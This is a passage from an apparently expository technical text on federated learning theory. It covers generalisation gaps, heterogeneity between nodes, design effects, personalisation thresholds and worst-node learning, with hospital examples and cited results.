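An upper bound that grows with the number of rounds doesn't imply that the gap grows too. In the mean-estimation problem, a step of size η replaces w by (1 − η)w + ηz. This update is linear, so the average of the nodes' models is the same whether they average after every step or only at the end. The gap is therefore the same for every R. With η = 0.01, V = 8, 1,000 examples per node and 100 nodes, it averages about 0.00008. In the bound of Chor and colleagues, one term has this same value with a single round but is 0.0008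 with 1,000 rounds, when the bound also includes another positive term for the links between rounds.

Similarly, the denominator in the general theorem of Sefidgaran and colleagues contains 2m/R − 1, because each round uses only m/R examples per node. More rounds make this term smaller, so the bound grows unless each round's model also depends less on that round's data. The stability ceiling doesn't apply to non-convex networks, so the ResNet-56 results are a reason to tune the number of rounds on held-out data.

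### A good model can have a large gap

The stability argument needs a smooth loss because a gradient step at a kink can push two nearly identical models apart. For the loss |w|, models just above and just below zero step in opposite directions and end up almost 2η apart, where η is the step size. Richards and Rebeschini therefore use uniform convergence over the region that training can reach for losses with kinks. This gives an excess risk bound of order (nm)^(−1/3), which they note is not sharp. For 100,000 examples in total, (nm)^(−1/3) is 0.022 and 1/√(nm) is 0.003.

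One pass of SGD achieves 1/√(nm) on such losses. Its guarantee bounds the excess risk directly, so the gap need not be small.

A variant of the problem with missing laboratory tests has a large gap. Every result is again 0, so a patient's loss is the length of w on the tests this patient had. Let each patient have any given test with probability 1/N³, where N = nm, and let there be so many tests that every possible sample of N patients has many tests in common. Two further convex terms steer the training:

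- A tiny linear term leaves a trace of each patient in some spare parameters, so the current model records which patients training has used.
- A maximum of linear functions, one for each possible record, has a tiny value but a slope of about 1. It raises w on a test that the current patient and all earlier ones had.

With a step size of 1/√N, each step raises the weight in w of a new test of this kind by 1/√N. The k-th patient had every test whose weight rose from step k onwards, so their loss at the final model is about √((N − k)/N). The average loss over the training patients is about ⅔. A new patient almost certainly had none of the N tests whose weights rose, so the population risk is close to its minimum of zero.

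The gap is then about −⅔, so the model does far worse on its training data than on new patients. Replacing one early patient would also change nearly all the tests that later steps raise, so the run is as unstable as possible. One-pass SGD still learns the problem, so a low population risk requires neither stability nor a small gap.

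## What does the i.i.d. assumption across nodes do?

Most of the rates so far assume that all nm examples are independent and come from one distribution. Hospitals with different patient populations, for example, violate this assumption. When the assumption fails, the 1/√(nm) rate still holds in some cases and fails completely in others, depending on which part fails, independence or the shared distribution, and on where the nodes will use the model.

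Suppose a textbook risk score misclassifies 10% of patients at half of the 100 hospitals and 30% at the other half. Each hospital tests the score on 1,000 patients, and together they measure an error rate near 20%. How accurate is this figure?

### New patients at the same hospitals

Let Fᵢ(w) be the expected loss of w on a new example from node i. If the nodes want a model for their own future examples, the population risk is the average over these n nodes, F(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ(w). The error of the pooled empirical risk is then

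F̂(w) − F(w) = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ ℓ(w, zᵢⱼ) − Fᵢ(w) ]

Each bracket has mean zero because it compares an example's loss with the risk of its own node. The examples are independent, so the cross terms vanish as before. The variance is therefore σ²/(nm) even if the nodes have different distributions, where σ² is now the average of the nodes' own loss variances.

For the textbook score, the loss variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at the better hospitals and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 at the worse ones, which averages to 0.15. The measured error rate has a standard deviation of 0.00122. With 100,000 independent draws from the hospitals' pooled patients, it would be 0.00126. The differences between hospitals make the estimate slightly more precise, because a sample with exactly 1,000 patients per hospital can't contain too many from the worse hospitals by chance.

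The proofs for trained models also work when the nodes have different distributions. Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities need independent examples but allow each to have its own distribution. The proof for linear predictors swaps each example with a fresh one, and the stability proof replaces each example with a fresh one. Both steps still work if the fresh example comes from the same node. The bound of 2LB/√(nm) therefore holds for the average of the nodes' risks, however much the nodes differ. The shared model can still have a high risk on some nodes when the average is low.

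One-shot averaging loses its guarantee when nodes draw from different distributions. In the least-squares problem with Y = Z³, suppose that half the nodes have only examples with Z = 1 and the other half only examples with Z = 2. Their fitted slopes average to 2.5 instead of the best slope, 3.4, however many examples each node holds.

### Hospitals that took no part

If other hospitals want to adopt the score, the 100 hospitals are themselves a sample, and not a large one.

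Let z be any quantity the nodes average, such as a loss or a length of stay. Node i has its own mean μᵢ, which varies between nodes around the overall mean μ with variance τ². The examples on a node vary around μᵢ with variance σ². The error of the pooled mean has two parts:

z̄ − μ = (1/n) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ) + (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ − μᵢ)

The left-hand sum averages n independent terms and the right-hand sum averages nm, so

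Var(z̄) = τ²/n + σ²/(nm)

All m examples on a node share the same deviation μᵢ − μ, so averaging within the node can't remove it.

If σ² = 1, τ² = 0.01, n = 100 and m = 1,000, the nodes' means differ by only about a tenth as much as the examples within a node. The variance of the estimate is τ²/n + σ²/(nm) = 0.0001 + 0.00001, so the typical error is 0.0105. The i.i.d. formula σ/√(nm) gives 0.0032, less than a third of that. Even with unlimited examples on every node, the error would still be τ/√n = 0.01. No better method could remove this error, because there would still be only 100 node means to average, even if each were known exactly.

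The same data give the average over these 100 hospitals to within about 0.0032 and the average over hospitals in general to within about 0.0105. For the textbook score, the errors are 0.0012 and 0.0101, so the measured 20% is accurate to within about one percentage point for hospitals that took no part.

For a fixed model w, the nodes can estimate the larger error without knowing τ². Each node reports its local empirical risk F̂ᵢ(w). The sample variance of these n values is about τ² + σ²/m, and dividing it by n estimates the variance of their mean around the expected risk on a new node.

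The same limit applies to training. Each node's dataset is one independent draw from a distribution over datasets, with loss F̂ᵢ(w), so every earlier i.i.d. bound applies with n in place of nm. For linear predictors this gives 2LB/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 nodes with L = B = 1, compared with 0.0063 for 100,000 i.i.d. examples. The 0.2 bound is for the worst case, in which a node's examples are nearly all alike.

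Differences between nodes affect the excess risk only if the best model differs from node to node. Suppose all hospitals have the same mean length of stay, but stays vary much more at some of them. The local risks then differ, and the measured risk may not match the risk at a new hospital. But every hospital has the same best model, μ, and the pooled mean still approaches μ at the rate 1/√(nm).

All of this assumes that the participating nodes are a random sample of the nodes that will use the model, which usually isn't true of phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that phones typically qualify for training at night, when they are idle, charging and on free wi-fi, so the data in any one round come disproportionately from places where it is night. Training may also need more memory than using the model does, which excludes cheaper phones. Adding more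 phones of the same sort doesn't reduce the errors caused by this unrepresentative sampling.

### Nodes that hold the same examples

Independence can also fail between nodes. In the extreme case, all n nodes hold copies of the same m examples. Every local model is then the same, averaging changes nothing, and the variance stays at σ²/m for any n.

A partial overlap can be almost as costly. Suppose every hospital adds the same public records to its own, so that a share s of each node's m examples is common to all nodes. The pooled mean then has variance

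(σ²/m)·[ s + (1 − s)/n ]

With s = 0.1, σ² = 1, m = 1,000 and n = 100, the typical error is 0.0104. An overlap of a tenth therefore increases the error about as much as the differences between nodes did above, but it is easier to correct. If each shared record is counted once instead of 100 times, there are 90,100 distinct examples and the error is 0.0033. This requires knowing which records are shared, which may be unknown when nodes keep their data private.

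### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians met these problems long before federated learning, because interviewers often question several people in the same household or town. Let ρ be the share of the total variance that lies between nodes (in the previous section, ρ was the spectral gap of a network):

ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

This is also the correlation between two examples on the same node. The two-level variance then becomes

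Var(z̄) = (τ² + σ²)/(nm) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor outside the brackets is the variance for nm independent examples from the mixed population. Leslie Kish, who wrote the 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*, called the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing nm by it gives the effective sample size. With the values above, ρ is 0.0099, the design effect is 10.9, and the 100,000 examples give the same variance as about 9,200 independent ones.

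The following table splits 100,000 examples over different numbers of nodes, with σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.01.

| Nodes | Examples per node | Error for these nodes | Error for new nodes | Effective sample size for new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0032 | 0.032 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0105 | 9,200 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0032 | 0.0045 | 50,500 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0032 | 0.0033 | 91,800 |

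With i.i.d. data, the error depended only on the product nm. Here, the error on new nodes is seven times smaller with 1,000 nodes of 100 examples each than with 10 nodes of 10,000 each. The two variance terms are equal at m = σ²/τ², or 100 examples per node. Beyond that point, more data from the same nodes cuts the error by at most a factor of √2.

Medical researchers use the same formula to plan trials that randomise whole clinics, as in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes*. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) uses it to show that when the number of clinics is fixed, some treatment effects are too small to detect however many patients each clinic recruits.

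Values of ρ near 0.01 are common in medicine. Stuart, Becque and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level*, estimated ρ for 55 outcomes in 17 primary care trials. The median was 0.016, and a quarter of the values were 0.03 or more. They also cite a review of 1,039 earlier estimates that found a typical value of 0.01. A ρ of 0.016 has little effect with 30 patients per practice, where the design effect is 1.5. With 1,000 records per node, the design effect is 17, so 100,000 records carry about as much information as 5,900 independent ones. At the largest value in the review, 0.186, they carry about as much as 540. These figures describe patients' outcomes, and the ρ of a model's losses may differ.

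In these trials, adjusting for patients' initial characteristics lowered the median ρ to 0.011. A model can likewise reduce τ² if its inputs explain why the nodes differ. Stuart and colleagues note that the design effect falls to 1 − ρ if every practice splits its patients equally between the two treatments, because both groups then share the practice's effects. Comparing two models on the same nodes cancels shared effects in the same way.

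### Nodes of different sizes

If node i holds mᵢ examples and its local result has weight pᵢ, where the weights sum to 1, the variance for the weighted average over these same nodes is

σ² Σᵢ pᵢ²/mᵢ

Weighting each node by its share of the data gives the minimum variance, σ²/N. Equal weights give a less precise estimate when nodes hold different amounts of data, as with the two hospitals that had 100 and 1,900 records.

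Equal weighting increases the error more when node sizes are more unequal. For two nodes with 10 and 990 examples, equal weights give a variance of σ²/39.6, about what 40 examples would give in a simple average. The typical error is about five times as large as with weighting by size.

In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) prove a bound for trained models that contains the same sum. They call N·Σᵢ pᵢ²/mᵢ the skewness of the weights. It is 1 when the weights match the node sizes, which gives the usual bound, and 25 for equal weights in this example. For losses in [0, 1] and fixed weights, the confidence term in their bound is √(skewness·ln(1/δ)/(2N)). At 95% confidence, equal weights raise this term from 0.039 to 0.19. If the guarantee has to cover every possible weighting at once, the bound uses the largest skewness, which comes from putting all the weight on the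 small node. The guarantee is then no better than one from 10 examples.

Changing the weights changes the quantity being estimated as well as the variance. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020) describes both weighting nodes by their number of examples and weighting them equally. If the two hospitals matter equally, weighting by size estimates the wrong quantity, with a bias of 0.49D when their means differ by D. The squared bias exceeds the variance saved once D is greater than about 0.32σ.

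More data can't remove such a bias. In an example by Mohri and colleagues, two nodes hold equal amounts of data. Every outcome on node 1 is "yes", as are half of those on node 2. The pooled logistic model predicts "yes" with probability ¾, and its loss on node 2 is 0.84. A model that predicts ½ has a loss of 0.69 on both nodes. The pooled model's loss on its worst node is therefore 0.14 higher, even with infinitely many examples.

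If the target is new nodes, and a node's size is unrelated to its mean, the variance is Σᵢ pᵢ²(τ² + σ²/mᵢ). The best weights are then proportional to 1/(τ² + σ²/mᵢ). For the nodes with 10 and 990 examples and σ² = 1, these weights are 9% and 91% when τ² = 0.01, and 48% and 52% when τ² = 1. The more the nodes differ, the closer the best weights are to equal, since each node is one draw from the population of nodes.

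### Two gaps instead of one

A model can thus do worse on new data for two reasons: the examples are new, or the node is new. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, gave each part a name:

- The out-of-sample gap is the risk on new examples from the participating nodes minus the risk on their training examples.
- The participation gap is the risk on nodes that took no part minus the risk on new examples from the participating nodes.

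The two add up to the whole generalisation gap. If all nodes have the same distribution, the participation gap is zero for every model.

For the pooled mean with the loss ½‖w − z‖², the average out-of-sample gap is σ²/(nm) and the average participation gap is τ²/n. With i.i.d. data, the average gap was the variance divided by the number of examples, and the same calculation applies at each of the two levels. With the values above, the two gaps are 0.00001 and 0.0001.

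To measure the gaps, Yuan and colleagues set aside some nodes entirely, usually 20%, and then some of the examples on each remaining node. They trained neural networks on six tasks: recognising handwritten digits (EMNIST-10) and characters (EMNIST-62), classifying small photographs into 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR), and predicting the next character in Shakespeare or the next word in posts on the programming site Stack Overflow. These are the accuracies, in per cent, when the nodes trained together without pooling their data:

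| Task | Training examples | New examples, same nodes | New nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST-10 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| EMNIST-62 | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| Shakespeare | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 |
| Stack Overflow | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 |

New nodes did worse on all six tasks, by 0.3 to 3 percentage points. The out-of-sample gap was larger than this participation gap on every task except EMNIST-10, partly because large networks can fit their training images almost perfectly, as on CIFAR-100. The participation gap was only 0.3 points on the two text tasks, and the table has no error bars. But it also appeared on every task when one machine trained on the pooled data, so it comes from the data rather than from how the nodes cooperate.

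The difference between nodes that took part in training and those that did not is larger among the nodes with the lowest accuracy than it is on average. On EMNIST-10, writers at the fifth percentile of accuracy scored 100% if they had taken part and 91.7% if they had not.

### How to simulate nodes that differ

The CIFAR images are not already divided among nodes, so researchers have to divide them. A common method is to give each node its own mix of labels and then draw images at random for each label. One node might hold mostly cats and another mostly lorries.

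Yuan and colleagues compared the label-based partition of the handwritten digits with a natural one, where each node is one writer. The label-based nodes differed more in their mix of digits, but their participation gap was much smaller. This is probably because a label-based node holds sixes from many writers, so a few hundred such nodes already cover most ways of writing a six. In the natural partition, a new node is a new writer, whose style the model may never have seen. An experiment with label-based nodes can therefore underestimate how much accuracy drops on new nodes, even when the nodes look very heterogeneous.

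They fixed this by grouping similar images. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, a clustering method groups the images within each label, and a matching step combines similar groups from different labels into one node. This restored the participation gap on both CIFAR datasets, and the CIFAR figures in the table come from nodes built this way.

Two further experiments that varied the number of nodes agree with the two-level formula. When more nodes took part, accuracy on new nodes rose and the participation gap tended to shrink. Yuan and colleagues then fixed the total number of digit images and compared 5% of the writers with 128 images each against 80% of the writers with 8 each. Accuracy was higher with more writers, both for writers who took part and for new ones. In the formula, using 16 times as many nodes with the same total nm leaves σ²/(nm) unchanged and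 divides τ²/n by 16. The networks aren't convex and their errors aren't simple averages, so only the direction of the change can be compared with the formula.

### Bounds for new nodes

For losses between 0 and 1, the bound of order 1/√n + 1/√(nm) in *Generalization in Federated Learning* covers both gaps. The proof works with coin tosses:

1. Draw 2n nodes from the population, arrange them in n pairs, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which node trains.
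2. On each node, arrange 2m examples in pairs and toss coins to decide which examples it trains on.
3. Measure how much the trained model reveals about the coins. If it reveals nothing about which node of a pair took part, it can't do better on that node on average.

Let I be the information about the coins for the nodes and I′ the information about the coins for the examples, both in nats. The participation gap is at most √(2I/n), and the out-of-sample gap is at most √(2I′/(nm)). If all nodes have the same distribution, the participation term is zero and only the 1/√(nm) term remains.

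The stated order assumes that I and I′ stay constant as the data grow, which the proof doesn't guarantee. The n coins for the nodes hold up to n·ln 2 nats of information. If the model reveals all of it, the bound is √(2·ln 2) ≈ 1.18, which is useless because the loss is at most 1. The rate therefore requires showing that the training method hides which nodes took part, for example by limiting how much one node can influence the result. Differential privacy provides such a limit by adding noise.

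A local model's participation gap is how much worse it does on another node than on its own. For Bregman losses, averaging the finished local models divides this gap by n, just as it divides the gap on the nodes' own data. In mean estimation, a local model's participation gap is τ² on average, so the averaged model's is again τ²/n.

The paper tested its bounds on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with 10 to 50 participating nodes and 10 to 250 examples on each. The bounds stayed below 1 and close to the measured gap. On MNIST, where the training error was small, the version with the faster rate 1/n + 1/(nm) was much tighter. On CIFAR-10 the square-root version was usually tighter. Computing either bound takes repeated training runs with different coin tosses and test data from nodes that took no part, so the bounds can be used to explain a gap after training but not to predict it.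 Most nodes held only two classes, which is an extreme partition by label, so the results don't show how the bounds behave when nodes differ in handwriting or in kinds of patients.

Real populations often have more than two levels. For example, patients belong to hospitals, and hospitals to regions. In *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning*, Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund (2026) model the data as a tree of any depth. They assume that the loss is Lipschitz and that all branches at the same level split into equally many parts. Their bound sums one term per level, which measures how far the distribution of the trained model shifts when one branch at that level replaces another. For bounded losses, it implies the coin-toss bound.

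They test the bound on estimating a mean when every level varies normally, with the loss |w − z|. Let level l have variance σ_l² and N_l branches in total. The exact average gap is then approximately

√(2/π) · ( Σ_l σ_l²/N_l ) / √( Σ_l σ_l² )

The sum in the numerator is the two-level variance formula extended to any number of levels. The bound is (2/√π)·Σ_l σ_l/N_l. With a single level it is only √2 times too large. In the running example with 100 nodes, the bound is 0.0011 and the exact gap is about 0.00009, so the bound is too large by a factor of 13. It is loose when the nodes differ only slightly, because it uses the standard deviation τ = 0.1 where the exact formula has roughly τ² = 0.01.

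The levels near the top of the tree matter most because they have the fewest branches. Suppose the 100 hospitals lie in 10 regions whose means also vary, with variance 0.01. The variance of the pooled mean was 0.00011, and this adds 0.01/10 = 0.001 to it. The typical error for a hospital in a new region rises from 0.0105 to 0.033, and recruiting more hospitals in the same 10 regions can't bring it below 0.032.

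## When should a node with unusual data train alone?

A hospital needs a model that works on its own future patients. If those patients are unusual, records from other hospitals can make the model less accurate for them. This section therefore considers the population risk Fᵢ of a single node rather than the average over all nodes. Pooling lowers the variance of that node's estimate but biases it toward the other nodes' data.

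Mean estimation shows exactly when the bias outweighs the gain. As before, node i has its own mean μᵢ, the node means have variance τ², and the examples on a node vary around μᵢ with variance σ². A node that works alone uses its local mean z̄ᵢ, whose squared error averages σ²/m. The pooled mean z̄ misses μᵢ for two reasons: the average of the n true node means differs from μᵢ, and the nm examples are noisy. The average of the node means includes μᵢ itself with weight 1/n, so its mean squared distance from μᵢ is τ²(1 − 1/n) rather than τ². The squared errors are

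alone: σ²/m

pooled: τ²(1 − 1/n) + σ²/(nm)

and subtracting them gives

pooled − alone = (1 − 1/n)·(τ² − σ²/m)

Training alone therefore gives a lower error exactly when τ² exceeds σ²/m. Adding nodes increases the difference between the two errors but doesn't change which is smaller.

With σ = 1 and m = 1,000, the threshold is τ ≈ 0.032. The previous section used τ = 0.1, where the pooled error is 0.0099 and the local error is 0.001. For the hospital stays, which have a variance of 8, the threshold is 0.09 days, or about two hours. If hospitals' true mean stays typically differ from the overall mean by more than that, a hospital with 1,000 records should use its own average.

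The same condition implies that a node should pool only if it has fewer than σ²/τ² examples. This threshold is about 60 patients at the median correlation of 0.016 that Stuart and colleagues found between patients of the same practice.

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, prove the threshold and ask which groups nodes would form voluntarily. In their examples, σ² = 10 and τ² = 1, so the threshold is 10 examples per node. Three nodes with 5 examples each have an error of 2 if they train alone, 1.5 in pairs and 1.33 all together. With 25 examples each, the errors are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, so every node does best alone.

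When nodes have different numbers of examples, the best grouping for one can be worse for another. Suppose two nodes have 5 examples each and a third has 25. The large node's error is lowest when it trains with one small node (0.39, against 0.40 alone). But the small node's error would then be 1.72, whereas it would be 1.5 if the two small nodes trained together. The small nodes therefore pool their data, and the large node trains alone.

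Donahue and Kleinberg also study linear regression, where the nodes average their fitted coefficients. With 50 independent normal inputs of variance 1, outcome noise of variance 1, and 1,000 examples per node, pooling gives a lower error than training alone if the between-node variances of the 50 coefficients add up to less than 50/949 ≈ 0.053. If all the coefficients vary equally, each can have a standard deviation of up to 0.032, as in mean estimation. If only one differs between nodes, its standard deviation can be up to 0.23, because pooling still improves the estimates of the other 49.

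### One unusual node among similar ones

The threshold on τ² describes an average node. For a particular node, let D be the distance between its mean and the average of the other nodes' true means. Its pooled squared error is (1 − 1/n)²D² + σ²/(nm), so training alone is better for this node when

D² > (n/(n − 1))·σ²/m

Suppose σ = 1, m = 1,000, n = 100 and τ = 0.02. Pooling has a lower average error than training alone, 0.0004 against 0.001. But if the node means follow a normal distribution, about 11 of the 100 nodes have a D above the limit of 0.032 and would do better alone.

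A node can't reliably tell whether it is one of the 11. Its only evidence about D is its local mean, which typically differs from the true mean by 0.032, an error as large as the limit. A node with D = 0.1 would usually notice the difference, because it is about three standard deviations.

### Mixing the local and the pooled estimate

A node doesn't have to choose. It can use (1 − α)z̄ᵢ + αȳ, where ȳ is the mean of all the other nodes' examples. Let e₀ = σ²/m be the squared error of z̄ᵢ, and e₁ the squared error of ȳ as an estimate of μᵢ. The two estimates come from separate data and z̄ᵢ is right on average, so the cross term vanishes and the error of the mixture is

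(1 − α)²e₀ + α²e₁

This error is smallest at α⋆ = e₀/(e₀ + e₁), where it equals (1 − α⋆)e₀. *Optimal Model Averaging* (Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues, 2021) derives this for any two distributions with finite means and variances. Since α⋆ is always above zero, giving the other nodes' data some weight always helps, however different they are.

If the node means vary with variance τ², then e₁ = (nτ² + σ²/m)/(n − 1). Writing v for σ²/m, the best weight and the resulting error are

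α⋆ = (1 − 1/n)·v/(v + τ²)

error = v·(τ² + v/n)/(τ² + v)

For 100 nodes with σ = 1 and m = 1,000:

| τ | Alone | Pooled | Best mixture | Weight on the other nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00011 | 0.00010 | 0.90 |
| 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0099 | 0.0009 | 0.09 |

The best mixture has a lower error than both pooling and training alone, unless the nodes are identical, in which case it is the pooled mean. It helps most at the threshold, where pooling and training alone have the same error and the mixture halves it. The mixture's error is always at least half the smaller of the other two, so a node that correctly chooses between pooling and training alone has at most twice the error of the best mixture.

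The best weight α⋆ depends on unknown quantities, so Grimberg and colleagues calculate how the error changes when a node uses a different weight. A weight α multiplies the error of training alone by 1 + α(α/α⋆ − 2), which reduces the error only if α is below 2α⋆. In the last row of the table, a weight of 0.05 reduces the error by 7%, out of a possible 9%, but a weight of 0.5 makes it 2.8 times as large as training alone. A small weight is therefore much safer than a large one.

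When there are many nodes, they can estimate the weight from their data, using the spread between and within nodes to estimate τ² and σ²/m. A node with only one other source for comparison can't estimate τ² this way.

A common training method, FedProx, produces such mixtures for general losses. Each node keeps its own model wᵢ and pays a penalty (λ/2)‖wᵢ − w‖² for its distance from a shared model w. With λ = 0 the nodes train alone, and as λ grows the result approaches pooled training. In mean estimation, node i ends at (z̄ᵢ + λz̄)/(1 + λ), and matching this with the best mixture gives

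λ = σ²/(mτ²)

So the best penalty is 1 exactly at the threshold, above 1 where pooling beats training alone, and below 1 where it doesn't.

### Choosing between the two extremes

A similar threshold holds for smooth, strongly convex losses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, let each node have its own best model wᵢ⋆ and measure heterogeneity by R², a bound on the squared distance between these models and their average. Translated into n nodes with m examples each, and ignoring constants, they prove that

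- pooled training has an excess risk of at most 1/(nm) + R² on a node's own distribution,
- training alone has an excess risk of at most 1/m,
- no method can guarantee less than min{1/m, R²} + 1/(nm).

Pooled training matches the lower bound when R² is below 1/m, and training alone matches it when R² is above 1/m, so one of these two simple methods is always optimal up to a constant. The lower bound assumes that the datasets are similar in size and that the number of nodes is at most some power of m.

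For a single node, the R² term in the upper bound for pooled training is κ³ times the one in the lower bound, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. With κ = 10, the two terms differ by a factor of 1,000, and the theorem doesn't determine where in that range the threshold lies. For the average over all nodes, the factor is only κ. The published version, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2023), calls the result an approximate alternative and adds that, under further conditions, pooled training followed by fine-tuning on each node's own data is also optimal.

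Chen and colleagues could not prove that FedProx is optimal. Their upper bound contains R/√m where the lower bound has R², and R/√m is larger when R² is below 1/m. They suspect that this gap comes from their proof. In mean estimation it certainly does, because FedProx with the right penalty gives exactly the best mixture.

They also suggest a way to choose without knowing R: train both models, test both on held-out data and keep the better one. One node's test can be too noisy to identify the better model. Suppose σ = 1 and a node with D = 0.1 trains on 800 of its examples and tests on the other 200. The pooled model's excess risk is about 0.005 and the local model's about 0.0006, but the measured difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.007. The node would choose the pooled model about a quarter of the time, which gives an average excess risk of about 0.0017, nearly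 three times that of training alone. If the 100 nodes combine their tests to make one decision for everyone, the standard deviation falls to 0.0007.

More recent methods learn shared and individual models at the same time. *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) takes into account the amount of communication, which is zero for a node that trains alone. *Best of Both Worlds in Federated LSA* (2026) studies a method that estimates the solution of a linear system at each node, and gives separate guarantees for low and high heterogeneity.

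### General convex losses

Without curvature, the local bound is of order 1/√m and the pooled bound of order 1/√(nm), plus a penalty for heterogeneity. The simplest penalty uses Δᵢ, the largest difference between Fᵢ(w) and the average risk F(w) over all allowed models. Switching from Fᵢ to F at the trained model costs at most Δᵢ, and switching back at the node's best model costs at most Δᵢ again. For linear predictors, pooled training therefore has an expected excess risk on node i of at most

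2LB/√(nm) + 2Δᵢ

against 2LB/√m for training alone. The pooled bound is lower if Δᵢ < (LB/√m)(1 − 1/√n), which is 0.028 for L = B = 1, m = 1,000 and n = 100.

*Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel, 2026) proves a condition of this kind for models that predict costs, which an optimiser then uses to make a decision, such as choosing a portfolio. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it compares two upper bounds. Suppose the lengths of stay at two hospitals have the same mean but variances of 6 and 10. Each hospital's risk differs from the average risk by 1 at every w, which is far above any such limit, yet pooling lowers the squared error of both hospitals, from 6/m and 10/m to 4/m.

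In this setting, tiny differences in data can also produce large differences in risk. Suppose two nodes must each choose the lowest-cost point in the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With costs (1, 1 + ε) for one node and (1 + ε, 1) for the other, the best choices are (1, 0) and (0, 1), however small ε is. If the set of choices has a curved boundary, the best decision moves only slightly. In experiments with 20 nodes, shared training was more robust in the curved case. A mixture of local and shared models, tuned on validation data, reduced both the total cost of bad decisions and the harm to the worst-off node.

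A better measure of heterogeneity ignores differences in risk that don't depend on w. Let ζᵢ be the largest difference between the gradients of Fᵢ and F over the allowed models. Two models of length at most B are at most 2B apart, so the difference Fᵢ − F changes by at most 2Bζᵢ between them. The pooled bound becomes

2LB/√(nm) + 2Bζᵢ

and it beats the local bound if ζᵢ < (L/√m)(1 − 1/√n). In the example with unequal variances, ζᵢ is zero.

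The two-coin problem shows that this threshold has the right order. Let node i toss a coin with bias ½ + ε or ½ − ε, and let all other nodes toss fair coins, which carry no information about node i's coin. The gradients differ by at most 2εL. Choosing ε as large as ζᵢ and the m tosses allow, the earlier argument shows that on one of the two problems every method has an excess risk on node i of at least

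min{ 0.1·LB/√m, ¼·Bζᵢ }

Adding nodes does not lower this bound. As with strongly convex losses, the better of pooling and training alone is optimal up to a constant, though the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 20.

When the loss has curvature λ, using the best shared model w⋆ adds at most ‖∇Fᵢ(w⋆)‖²/(2λ) to the node's error, while training alone gives an error of order L²/(λm). The two are comparable when the gradient is of order L/√m, which is the same threshold as without curvature. In both cases, pooling helps as long as the node's gradients differ from the average by less than the sampling noise in a gradient computed from m examples.

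When the nodes share a best model, the threshold on ζᵢ gives only an upper bound on the damage from pooling. Suppose outcomes follow the same line at every hospital, but some hospitals have sicker patients and so larger inputs. The hospitals' gradients can differ greatly away from this line, but they are all zero at the line itself, so pooling adds no bias.

### One model that must serve every node

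Sometimes the nodes must share one model. For example, a regulator may approve only one risk score and require that it work at every hospital. The goal is then to minimise the risk on the worst node, max Fᵢ(w). This problem is known as collaborative or multi-distribution learning, and papers on it use k instead of n for the number of nodes.

The benchmark is the best shared model, which may be much worse than the nodes' own models. If two hospitals have true mean stays of 4 and 6 days, the best shared estimate is 5, with an excess risk of 0.5 at each. A hospital that trains alone on 1,000 records has an excess risk of about 0.004. A guarantee relative to the best shared model is therefore not enough to decide whether a node should join.

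The standard results concern classifiers from a class with VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that models in the class can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with an intercept, d is the number of inputs plus one. Learning one distribution to within ε takes on the order of d/ε² examples, so collecting enough from every node takes dn/ε². Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, prove that on the order of

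(d + n)/ε²

examples in total are enough, up to logarithms, which matches the known lower bound. With d = 20, n = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is 12,000 examples instead of 200,000.

The method treats the problem as a game between a learner and an opponent who chooses how much each node counts:

1. All nodes start with the same weight.
2. The learner finds the model with the lowest empirical risk on the weighted mixture of the nodes' data.
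3. The opponent raises the weights of the nodes on which this model does badly.
4. The learner draws more examples where the new weights require them, reuses the old ones, and repeats from step 2.

The final predictor picks at random among the models from all rounds. Learning a model on the mixture takes roughly d/ε² examples, and measuring the loss on each node to within ε takes roughly n/ε² in total, as with the coins.

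*The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) had posed the (d + n)/ε² rate as an open problem. At the time, the best upper bounds had an extra term of order dn/ε or d/ε⁴. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) solved the problem at about the same time, with a slightly larger bound and an algorithm that takes exponential time.

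The saving requires being able to draw more examples from difficult nodes. If every node has a fixed set of m examples, the guarantee for the worst node doesn't improve with n. Suppose one node has a hard problem and all the others have a low loss that doesn't depend on the model. The worst-node risk is then the hard node's risk, and only that node's m examples carry information about it. For convex losses, the two-coin problem again gives a lower bound of 0.1·LB/√m. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) studies the cases in between, where the learner can choose the source of new examples only a limited number of times.

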